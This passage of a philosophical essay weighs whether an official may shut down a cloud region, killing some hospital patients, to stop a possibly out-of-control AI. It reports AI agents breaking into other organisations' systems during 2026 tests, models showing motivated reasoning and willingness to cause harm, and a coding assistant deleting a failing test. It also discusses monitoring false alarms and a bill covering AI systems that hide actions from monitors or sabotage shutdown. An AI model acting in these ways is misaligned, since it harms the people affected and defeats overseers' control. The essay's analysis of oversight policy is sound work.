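| Take a weighted average of the two ends of the range | Shut down, unless the dangerous end gets a weight below about one in 20,000 |

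The first rule leaves the official free to do either, which avoids overstating the evidence but is little help in an urgent decision. The second gives an answer by considering only the most frightening probability. That answer would reverse if the advisers couldn't rule out an equally large chance that the shutdown itself would cause a catastrophe, because the worst toll from shutting down would then be 4 million plus the 200 patients. The third needs a weight, and the evidence that didn't provide a probability won't provide a weight either.

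Using a range of probabilities does not by itself stop enormous stakes from determining the decision. With 10¹⁶ future lives, even the lowest q in this range saves 5 million lives in expectation, so the first rule also favours the shutdown. Kowalczyk generalises this point in *Saving Fanaticism*. If every probability in the range is above some fixed positive number, a large enough population makes the long shot the better option under all of them, but no population is large enough if the range extends to zero. An objector who relies on imprecision therefore has to claim that the shutdown might make no difference or might do harm. That is often reasonable, since h is as hard to estimate as the rest of q.

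Kowalczyk defends fanaticism, at least for rescues, but he thinks people have good reason to hesitate over particular cases because even reliable sources have a margin of error. A thermometer reading of 20.0°C may mean only that the temperature is between 19.9 and 20.1°C. In his example, a trustworthy expert says that a small donation has a one in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, or 1.25 lives in expectation. If the expert's margin of error is even as small as one in 100 quadrillion, the true expectation could be anything from 0.25 to 2.25 lives. A rational person could accept fanaticism and still be quite unsure whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain.

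Estimates of tiny probabilities are vulnerable because an error too small to matter for a probability of 10 per cent can be several times the size of the estimate. In the worked example, a threefold error in each of the three inputs could put the expected saving anywhere from 148 lives to 108,000, a range that includes the 200 deaths.

But being unsure which option is better doesn't settle which to choose. The middle of Kowalczyk's range is still 1.25 lives, which is more than one. Uncertainty may even strengthen the case for the shutdown. If 148 and 108,000 lives were equally likely, the average would be about 54,000, over thirteen times the original estimate.

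### How doubt can raise a probability

In 2008, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave this effect a precise form. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the probability that a reader needs is

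P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens if the argument is flawed. The probability of both is one in a million, so the overall probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the report's argument.

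It is generous to assume that only one in 1,000 scientific arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide mistakes into errors in the theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculation. Even calculation errors are common. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

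One test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists never published a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of less than one in 10⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. A second argument for safety helps if it is independent of the first, because both would have to be wrong for the conclusion to lose its support.

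Ord and colleagues limit the point to very small estimates. A flaw in the argument could mean that the risk is lower than the report calculated, but if the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion. The same allowance for error would barely change an estimate of 10 per cent, and it would lower an estimate of 99.9 per cent.

This is a problem for an objector who dismisses the shutdown by calculating that q is one in a billion. If there is a 1 per cent chance that her calculation is badly wrong, and q would be one in 10,000 in that case, then q is about one in a million, and the shutdown saves 8,000 lives in expectation instead of eight. But q, unlike an ordinary probability, can be negative, so her estimate could also be far too high, and doubt about it need not raise q.

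In the comments on the GiveWell post, Karnofsky objected that the paper used the kind of adjustment he opposes, because it assumed a 90 per cent chance that its own argument failed and found that the remaining 10 per cent still made a large difference. Ord answered that the paper was consistent with Bayesian reasoning but used a different prior. They agree that doubt about an estimate should move it towards what you would have believed without that estimate. This tends to raise estimates of tiny probabilities and lower estimates of huge benefits.

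Both descriptions can fit the same shutdown. A one in a billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ future lives is both a tiny probability and an expected benefit of 10 million lives. An official will revise the case for a shutdown upwards if she starts from her experience of probabilities, but downwards if she starts from her experience of how much good emergency orders do. Neither formula specifies which experience she should start from.

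### The dispute over AI risk estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a suitable starting point for estimating the risk from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use records of similar past events, as insurers do, but human extinction caused by AI has no similar precedent. The second is to use theory, as astronomers do when they combine observations of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is to rely on a forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as a feeling expressed as a number.

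The forecasts differ. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction.

| Risk of extinction from AI by 2100 | Lower quarter of forecasts ends at | Median | Upper quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting) | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

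Few participants changed their minds. A good record of predicting elections or wars doesn't settle whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. It would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone who exaggerates rare dangers can therefore look like an excellent forecaster for a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI research or forecasting.

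They conclude that a state that imposes heavy burdens on people owes them a justification they could accept, and that a hunch is not enough. They want governments to adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think might increase the risk. Since then they have argued that AI is a "normal technology" and that governments should address its dangers mainly by making society more resilient. Backup systems for hospitals would easily pass their test, but switching off a cloud region would not, because it does only harm if the threat is not real.

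A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point using the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its engineers warned NASA before it exploded in 1986, though they too had no large set of past launches to draw on. When a decision cannot wait and doing nothing is one of the options, officials have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. The paper also gives the common answer to Pascal's mugging, that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

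The tournament figures are good evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but poor evidence for any particular probability. They are also estimates of baseline risk, so even if everybody agreed on 3 per cent, the official would still have to guess how much one shutdown would lower it.

### What the companies' own assessments add

More recent assessments concern particular AI systems and mostly avoid numbers. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the company's strongest models at the time. It divides the danger from misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) into separate claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the company would probably contain the harm from less severe kinds. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the result is a product of several terms, much like the formula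 for q, but the terms are rated in words.

Describing probabilities in words avoids the false precision of invented decimals, but words are hard to multiply. If "unlikely" can mean anything from 5 to 30 per cent, multiplying three "unlikely" probabilities gives a result between about one in 8,000 and one in 37. Either could be called "low" in ordinary speech, but both are far above the break-even probability for the cloud region, which is one in 40 million. An overall rating of low risk therefore can't show that a shutdown would be unjustified.

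METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has reviewed several of these assessments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

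A reassurance based on models' limited abilities stops holding as the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much fuller access, again found that catastrophic risk had been low for the models of mid-July. It also said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

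### The incidents of 2026 as evidence

Several AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it would slow down developing new models after an agent under test hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a fifth case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

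How much these cases reveal about the models depends partly on who is to blame. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts a critic's accusation that Anthropic told Congress the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, then later retreated from that position. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company also raised its rating for a category of danger that includes AI models tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low".

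The incidents make it harder to dismiss an alarm as science fiction, because capable systems have now done serious things that nobody authorised. The chance that an alarm is true, *a*, should therefore be higher than it would have been a year earlier. The incidents are much weaker evidence about *c*, the chance that such a system goes on to cause a catastrophe. Even if all six counted as real losses of control, six incidents without a catastrophe are statistically compatible with any value of *c* up to about 39 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that *c* is below 0.1 per cent, the figure in the worked example, would take about 3,000 incidents without a catastrophe. Also, how a model behaves in a test when it believes it is attacking a simulation may be a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere.

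These incidents can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of past tests, but that search missed a fourth, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. That was true of public use, but the January incident had already happened in testing and went unnoticed until August, too late for an emergency switch to help. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In most of those records the model probably had no chance to escape control, so four in 481 million is not the rate at which AI systems do so.

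### False alarms and the cost of a policy

Suppose a monitoring program checks AI systems every week, and each system has a one in 100,000 chance of being out of control in a given week. The program detects 90 per cent of the systems that are out of control and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These rates are invented, and the searches just described suggest that 90 per cent is optimistic.

In 100 million checks there would be 1,000 real cases, and the program would catch 900 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so the chance that a given alarm is real is about 900 in 1,000,900, or one in 1,100. People often expect a much higher figure from a program that is 90 per cent reliable, because they overlook how many harmless systems it checks.

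If the authorities shut down a region after every alarm, and each shutdown killed 200 people, about 220,000 people would die for every true alarm. Acting on a true alarm saves 400,000 lives in expectation under the earlier guesses for *c* and *s*, so the policy still narrowly passes the test. The advisers had put *a* at 1 per cent. If *a* is instead one in 1,100, the expected saving from a single shutdown falls from 4,000 lives to about 360.

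Looking at the whole policy doesn't change this ratio, but it makes the numbers much easier to understand. Each year, a country that monitored 1,000 AI systems weekly would have about 520 alarms and kill 104,000 people by responding to them. On average, fewer than one alarm every two years would come from a system that was really out of control, and the policy would avert one catastrophe every 43,000 years. The figure of 360 lives might persuade an official looking at a single alarm, but no government would adopt a rule of responding this way to every alarm.

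A defender of expected value might say that this proves only that the program is bad. That is largely right, and it is a reason to choose policies in advance, while someone can still improve the program. Engineers can measure its false-alarm rate by running it on systems known to be harmless, and its detection rate by staging break-outs in a closed laboratory, although a real system may behave differently. The prior is much harder to measure. If it were one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real would rise to about one in 12.

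### Waiting for a second test

Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of evidence support it. The table shows how this applies to alarms, using tests with the same error rates as the first test.

| Independent tests that must all sound the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real | Deaths per true alarm | Real cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,100 | 220,000 | 90% |
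| 2 | 1 in 13 | 2,700 | 81% |
| 3 | 88% | 230 | 73% |

Adding a second test cuts the deaths per true alarm by a factor of more than 80, but it also misses another tenth of the real cases. The tests have to be independent, and two programs reading the same logs would not be.

Testing takes time, so the official has to weigh the benefit of a test against the harm of delay. After one alarm, an immediate shutdown saves 360 lives in expectation and causes 200 deaths, a net gain of 160. If she waits and acts only on a second alarm, she saves 90 per cent of the 360 and almost never has to shut down the region, so the expected deaths from the shutdown fall to about two. The net gain doubles to roughly 320, an improvement that decision theorists call the value of information. Waiting is the better choice unless the delay would cut the shutdown's chance of working by more than half.

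When the evidence is strong, however, she should act at once. Suppose engineers have watched a system lock out its operators, and the shutdown would save 80 million lives in expectation. A test that misses one real case in ten would lose 8 million of those lives and spare about 109 patients. Cases in between are more awkward. If she accepts the advisers' original estimate of 4,000 lives, the missed cases would lose 400 lives and the wait would spare only 196, so by the formula the test isn't worth running. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, hardly any test would justify even a brief delay. Karnofsky noticed the same defect in charity. When a rough formula makes one action look far better than everything else, it leaves no reason to check the formula, although that is when checking matters most.

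An official who doubts the figure of 4,000 has reason to spend an hour checking it, provided that the system can't use the hour to escape. In the meantime she can cut the region's outside connections and, if it is safe, warn the hospitals, so that fewer patients die if the second test also sounds the alarm.

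## Causing some deaths to reduce the risk of many

Suppose the second test also sounds the alarm, and the official now has a value of q she trusts. Someone who accepts every number in the calculation can still object that she has no right to kill patients for a small chance of saving everyone else. We can start with a simpler case, in which she kills nobody and only chooses whom to save.

### Two islands and a volcano

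Kowalczyk defends long shots in such cases without assuming that anyone should maximise expected value. In one example, a volcano threatens two islands, and you captain the only rescue boat, which can't go to both. One person lives on the small island, which you are certain to reach. Four people live on the large island, but rough seas give you only a one in three chance of reaching it.

Kowalczyk first considers an "opaque" version, in which nobody knows who is where. You have a list of the five inhabitants but have lost the address book, so each of them is equally likely to be the one on the small island.

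| Destination | Each person's chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Small island | 1/5 = 3/15 |
| Large island | 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 |

Under Kowalczyk's greater-chance principle, a rescue option is better if it gives every affected person a higher probability of survival. When the address book is missing, heading for the large island gives all five people a better chance, so it is the better choice.

Three more principles extend this result to the original case, where you know who lives where. Impartiality is the principle that saving some number of people is as good as saving the same number of other people. Under statewise indifference, two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state of the world, here a calm sea or a rough one. With or without the address book, going to the small island saves one person in any weather, while going to the large one saves four people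 if the sea is calm and nobody if it is rough. By the first two principles, each trip is therefore as good with the address book as without it. By transitivity, the large island is also the better choice when you know where everyone lives.

The argument works for any numbers. With n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, each person's chance of survival in the opaque version is n ÷ (n + m) if you go to the small island and p × m ÷ (n + m) if you go to the large one. The large island is better whenever p × m is greater than n. This is the expected-value test, but Kowalczyk derives it from principles that don't involve expected value.

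The cloud region case also has an opaque version, in which everyone on Earth is equally likely to be one of the 200 patients who die. Everyone's chance of survival then improves if q × 8 billion is greater than 200, as in the worked example.

The argument should appeal to many people who dislike expected-value reasoning. Even someone who ignores small probabilities in her own life has reason to prefer a higher chance of survival when nothing else is at stake. Kowalczyk also describes a very cautious moral view that gives absolute priority to avoiding the worst level of welfare, and shows that it satisfies all four principles. But the argument is incompatible with applying a probability floor to the total number of lives saved. Kowalczyk thinks such a floor is implausible, because using it means ignoring a possibility that no individual could reasonably ignore.

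The principles contradict one another if infinitely many people might exist. Kowalczyk describes two ways of helping people in an infinite row. Both have the same chances of saving one person, two people, four people and so on, but the first always starts at the front of the row and gives every person a better chance of being saved than the second does. The greater-chance principle implies that the first is better, while the other principles imply that the two are equally good. Kowalczyk suggests that "better" may have no single correct meaning for infinite populations, and that the argument survives for finite ones. An official who counts only the 8 billion people now alive can ignore this problem.

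### Killing, withdrawing help and side effects

Kowalczyk's conclusion is about which option is best, and he acknowledges that this doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates the difference with a bystander who can stop a driverless train before it runs over an unconscious man, but would make the passengers late by doing so. With enough passengers, the delays might add up to more harm than the man's death, but Curran thinks the bystander must stop the train anyway.

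The islands also differ from the cloud region because the volcano, not the captain, kills whoever the boat doesn't reach. Suppose instead that the person on the small island is safe behind a sea wall, and the boat can reach the other four only by breaking the wall. The numbers are the same, so the four principles still favour the large island. But many people would say that the captain may not drown someone who was in no danger to get a one in three chance of saving four others.

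Cutting the power may differ somewhat from breaking the wall, because most of the patients would die of their own illnesses. A stroke patient would die of the stroke, after losing a service that would have sped up her treatment. Many philosophers think that a doctor who switches off a ventilator she has been running lets the patient die, whereas an intruder who switches it off kills him. The doctor stops giving her own help, while the intruder interferes with someone else's.

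If that distinction matters, the morality of the shutdown depends on who carries it out. Like the doctor, the data centres' operator would be withdrawing its own service. But the hospitals pay for that service and gave up their alternatives because the operator promised to provide it. If a climber persuades her partner to unclip from the cliff and trust her rope, and then lets go, she can't say she only stopped helping. A government that orders the operator to cut the power is interfering with another party's help, although it also has authority over the operator and a duty to protect the patients.

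A foreign state that severed the region's cables or bombed its substations would be most like the intruder. Whatever international law allows, it would destroy help that others were providing to people who had no say in choosing its government. It would therefore need a stronger justification than the operator would for the same 200 deaths. A strong enough justification could still exist, since the foreign state's own population would also die in the catastrophe.

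Another defence relies on the doctrine of double effect. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) discusses a strict version, on which it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but it may be permissible to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good aim. People use the doctrine to explain why a pilot may bomb a military target knowing that some civilians will die, but may not bomb civilians to demoralise the enemy.

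The hospital deaths would be a side effect in this sense, because the shutdown would stop the AI just as well if every patient survived. The foreign state would lose this defence if it cut off the hospitals to force the host government to act against the AI, because it would then be using the danger to the patients to apply pressure. Even for the operator, the doctrine only removes an absolute prohibition. The good that the shutdown might do must still be large enough to justify the deaths, so the dispute over what a five in 10 million chance is worth remains.

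Huemer also reports an objection from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, who doubt that people can be certain of their own intentions. This is a problem for anyone who wants to avoid any risk of breaking an absolute rule. It matters less in the cloud region, where officials could easily show their intentions by warning the hospitals and restoring power as soon as possible.

### Rights when the harm is uncertain

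Suppose the patients have an absolute right that nobody cause their deaths, even as a side effect. The official can't be certain that the shutdown will kill anyone, so she needs to know how this right applies to risks. Huemer considers three possibilities. If the right forbids any action that might kill an innocent person, it forbids almost everything, including driving to work. If it applies only when a death is certain, it hardly ever applies, and a small doubt about the hospital studies would permit the shutdown. The third possibility is that the right forbids actions whose chance of killing someone is above a threshold, say 0.1 per cent.

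The shutdown is nearly certain to kill at least one person, so its total risk exceeds any plausible threshold. But thresholds give strange results when several risks combine. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) imagine two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop them only by shooting them. You may shoot a skier who is causing an avalanche on purpose but never one who is doing so innocently, and you can't tell whether either skier is acting on purpose.

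Suppose you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5 per cent, and each of two skiers has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent, so you may not shoot both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that if you evaluate each shot separately, you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one bullet that passes through both. Similarly, if switching off each of two buildings had an independent 4 per cent chance of killing someone, an official who evaluated each order separately could switch them off with two orders but not with one.

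The philosophers Aboodi, Borer and Enoch would apply the threshold to each possible victim separately. The result for the cloud region then depends on how the official describes the victims. For the 10 million people who rely on the region's hospitals, the risk is one in 50,000 each, as before, which is below the threshold of 0.1 per cent. If all 200 deaths fall among 20,000 patients already on the wards, each patient's risk is one in 100, which is above the threshold. (That is close to the extra risk that Neprash and colleagues found among older American inpatients during ransomware attacks.) Huemer's objection to this approach resembles Kosonen's objection to floors for each person. An official could expose 10 million people to a risk of just under 0.1 per cent each and expect to kill nearly 10,000 of them.

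A right doesn't have to be absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that forbids killing one person unless doing so would save at least 1,000. Under this rule, each killing counts as much as 1,000 deaths that somebody fails to prevent.

| How much worse causing a death is than failing to prevent one | Weight of the 200 deaths | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
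| No worse | 200 | 1 in 40 million |
| 10 times | 2,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| 1,000 times | 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

The shutdown in the worked example saves 4,000 lives in expectation, so it passes if causing a death is ten times worse than failing to prevent one, but fails if causing a death is 1,000 times worse. Whether the shutdown counts as killing or as withdrawing help could therefore decide whether it passes. If engineers have watched a system lock out its operators, the shutdown saves 80 million lives in expectation and passes at every weight in the table.

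Absolutists can also use expected utility if they cap the value of saving lives. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. An absolutist could then accept up to a 10 per cent risk of killing one person to save enough others, but never a certain killing. With those numbers, the official could not order the shutdown even if the catastrophe were certain without it. The 200 patients would then die along with everyone else, and it is hard to see how refusing would respect their rights.

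### Contractualism about risk

Contractualism offers a different way to respect the patients as individuals. According to the theory, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, an action is right only if the person acting can justify it to each individual affected. In the standard version, the strongest individual complaint decides the matter, however many people have weaker ones. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints by people's prospects beforehand or by how things turn out.

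Frick (2015) defends the first approach in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018) explains it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| First | Every child survives but loses the use of one leg |
| Second | Each child has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and an independent 0.1 per cent chance of death |
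| Third | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whose names doctors already know will die |

Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first because a parent who cared only about one child would choose the second, whichever child it was. He prefers the first to the third because nobody could justify the third to the 1,000 children who are sure to die. A contractualist who judges by outcomes chooses the first vaccine over both others. The second is virtually certain to leave some child dead, and that child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

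In the worked example, both approaches favour leaving the power on. If we judge by people's prospects, a patient on a ward can complain of a one in 100 risk of death from the shutdown, while nobody can complain of a risk above five in 10 million if the official does nothing. If we judge by outcomes, the shutdown will almost certainly leave someone dead. The person who would fare worst if the power stays on could also complain of death, but the official has to discount that complaint by its probability, which is the same five in 10 million.

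Curran uses almost the same numbers. Her philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research. The research would lower the risk that an AI catastrophe kills a country of 100 million people from 10 in 10 million to 5 in 10 million, which saves 50 lives in expectation. Curran argues that if we may not add up weak complaints, the philanthropist should treat the patients, whichever approach to risk we take. The case against an official who would cause the patients' deaths is stronger, because the philanthropist only decides whom to help.

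Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a similar choice. A hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will die. You can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. Removing the risk would save 800 lives in expectation. Francis accepts that no number of headaches can outweigh a death, but argues that a small risk of death is different from a headache. The New Yorkers will die if the risk materializes, so their complaints should count alongside those of the Texans.

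This seems right about rescues. The usual reason for refusing to add up headaches is that nobody suffers the total. An AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people or none, rather than divide a few thousand deaths into 8 billion small inconveniences. But Francis, like Kowalczyk, compares people whom someone might save. Even if the 8 billion complaints count, they would still have to outweigh any extra objection the patients have to an official causing their deaths.

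### Identified and statistical lives

The people who would die in the hospitals are statistical victims, meaning that officials can predict roughly how many will die but not who. Many people would do more to save a known person than an unknown one, and Frick defends this preference. In his example, rescuers can save Jones, a trapped miner, or spend the money making the mine safer for 100 others, whose risk of a fatal accident would fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The safety work would save two lives in expectation. Frick would save Jones, because nobody else has as strong a complaint as a man facing certain death.

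With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives in expectation, and Frick agrees that his theory then favours Jones too much. He suggests that contractualists should also consider the total loss of life. Rüger finds this ad hoc. Francis raises a more damaging objection: if considering total loss of life gives the right answer in such cases, without weighing headaches against deaths, contractualists may not need a separate principle about individual prospects. This matters for the shutdown because the worked example also has 20 lives saved in expectation for each life lost, although Jones would die in an accident and the patients would die because of an order.

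Rüger also doubts that a complaint should depend on whether anyone knows the victim's name. He changes the third vaccine so that doctors have tested all the children and know that it will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but have lost the records. Judged by prospects, each child now has only a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, so Frick's theory allows the vaccine. Yet the same number of children would die if the doctors still had the records. The theory would also wrongly let the official in the cloud region weaken the patients' complaints by refusing to look at the ward lists, which would reduce the highest known risk from one in 100 to one in 50,000.

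Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, tries to solve this problem by asking whether a victim's fate is already fixed. He uses cases by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, in which a comet carrying a deadly pathogen threatens millions of people and every way of stopping it harms someone. One method will make a Florida man, Bob Johnson, lose his leg. The other releases dust over California that will kill exactly one of its 40 million residents, who has an unidentified genetic weakness. Steuwer argues that this person is certain to die if the dust is released, whether or not anyone knows who it is, so the government should choose the method that makes Bob lose his leg.

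In a second case, a truly random spin of a giant roulette wheel picks the Californian who will die. Otsuka would still protect the Californian, but Steuwer would let the government spin the wheel, because before the spin no particular person is certain to die.

A shutdown could have both kinds of victim. A patient who is due to receive a drug tonight, and whose allergy to it is recorded only in the cloud, is like the Californian with the genetic weakness. Someone who ends up in a road accident by chance on the second day is more like the victim of the wheel. On Steuwer's view, the official owes the patient a full justification for a death, even though she can't name him. She can also address his complaint by giving the hospital enough warning to print its allergy lists.

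### When the shutdown also protects the patients

The patients would also die in an AI catastrophe, so the shutdown both protects and endangers them. Whether they gain overall depends on q. The first two rows of the table spread the same 200 deaths over different groups.

| Person | Risk from the shutdown | If q is 5 in 10 million | If q is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20,000 patients on the wards | 1 in 100 | Adds 20,000 times as much risk as it removes | Adds about as much risk as it removes |
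| One of 10 million people who rely on the hospitals | 1 in 50,000 | Adds 40 times as much risk as it removes | Removes 500 times as much risk as it adds |
| Anyone elsewhere | None | Removes a small risk | Removes a large risk |

In the worked example, the fact that the patients share the danger hardly helps to justify their deaths. If the official had done nothing, their chance of dying would have been about five in 10 million. She asks them to bear a far greater risk than the one she removes for them, and nearly all the benefit goes to other people.

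At 1 per cent, the official can tell everyone who relies on the hospitals that the shutdown was in their own interest when she ordered it. Frick justifies the second vaccine in the same way. The official can say almost the same to patients on the wards, although someone with only weeks to live gains little from preventing a catastrophe that might be months away. The Pascalian objection is therefore strongest when q is so small that the people who bear the harm have almost nothing to gain.

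A government could also seek agreement before an emergency. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom the encyclopedia quotes, holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Suppose many countries agreed to shut down any region where the evidence met an agreed standard. Everyone would accept a small risk from shutdowns in their own region in return for protection from AI systems in the others. Nobody would know where the next alarm would be, so they would be like the islanders when the address book is missing.

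The resemblance would be imperfect, because old and sick people would bear more of the risk in every region. *So severe and close restraint* describes the response to COVID-19 in spring 2020 as a massive transfer of risk from old people to young ones. A shutdown would instead shift risk onto people in hospital, many of them old. A fair system would have to compensate for this, for instance by paying for backup records in every hospital.

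Rüger gives another reason to be careful with arguments from ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of thick glass and one of ordinary glass. He makes you choose between a shot at the ordinary box, which will kill the hostage inside, and shots at the other 25, which will permanently disfigure the hostages in them. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. On a scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health), the disfigured hostages would score 9.5.

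If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected score of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so everyone's prospects are better if you let one person die to spare 25 others a much smaller harm. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

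Kowalczyk's argument avoids this result because it compares deaths only with deaths. A shutdown agreement would need the same restriction, or it could allow officials to kill a few patients to protect millions of people from a minor loss, such as a day without banking. A foreign state that acted without an agreement could not claim that the patients belonged to a system that worked to their advantage. It would have to show that the shutdown was likely enough to prevent their deaths, or explain why they should die for other people's safety.

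## What shutdown laws require in place of a calculation

A government that writes a shutdown law has to decide what officials must show before they use it. The main proposals of 2026 set conditions instead of requiring anyone to multiply a probability by a number of lives. One kind of condition, a probability floor, rules out acting on dangers that are too unlikely. Another, an evidence requirement, makes officials establish some fact first. A third, a limit on harm, forbids an order that does too much damage, however good the reasons for it.

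### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. On 6 August Lieu said on CNBC that he wanted it passed by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

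The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the Secretary may order a company to act.

| Covered incident | Must it have caused harm? |
|---|---|
| The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage | Yes |
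| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one | No |
| The system hides a capability, intention or action from whatever monitors it or can shut it down | No |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No |

This is an evidence requirement on *a*, the chance that the alarm is true. Advisers who put that chance at 1 per cent cannot honestly determine that an incident has occurred, so the bill would block the shutdown in the worked example even though the formula favours it. The bill doesn't state how sure the Secretary must be. If "has occurred" means "more likely than not", *a* must be above 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, with the advisers' other guesses unchanged, the shutdown would save 200,000 lives in expectation instead of 4,000.

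The bill doesn't require the Secretary to estimate *c*, the chance that an out-of-control system goes on to cause a catastrophe, even though the case for a shutdown depends on it. If *c* were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, that same shutdown would save only 200 lives in expectation and break even. Because the bill sets no minimum for *c*, an official who could prove that a system hid something from its monitors could order a shutdown without any evidence that the system was dangerous.

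The definition of loss of control is also very broad. A programming assistant that deletes a failing test, when its operator wanted it to fix the fault, has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Companies might have hundreds of such incidents a year. The Secretary cannot shut down a major AI system over a deleted test, because any action must also be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

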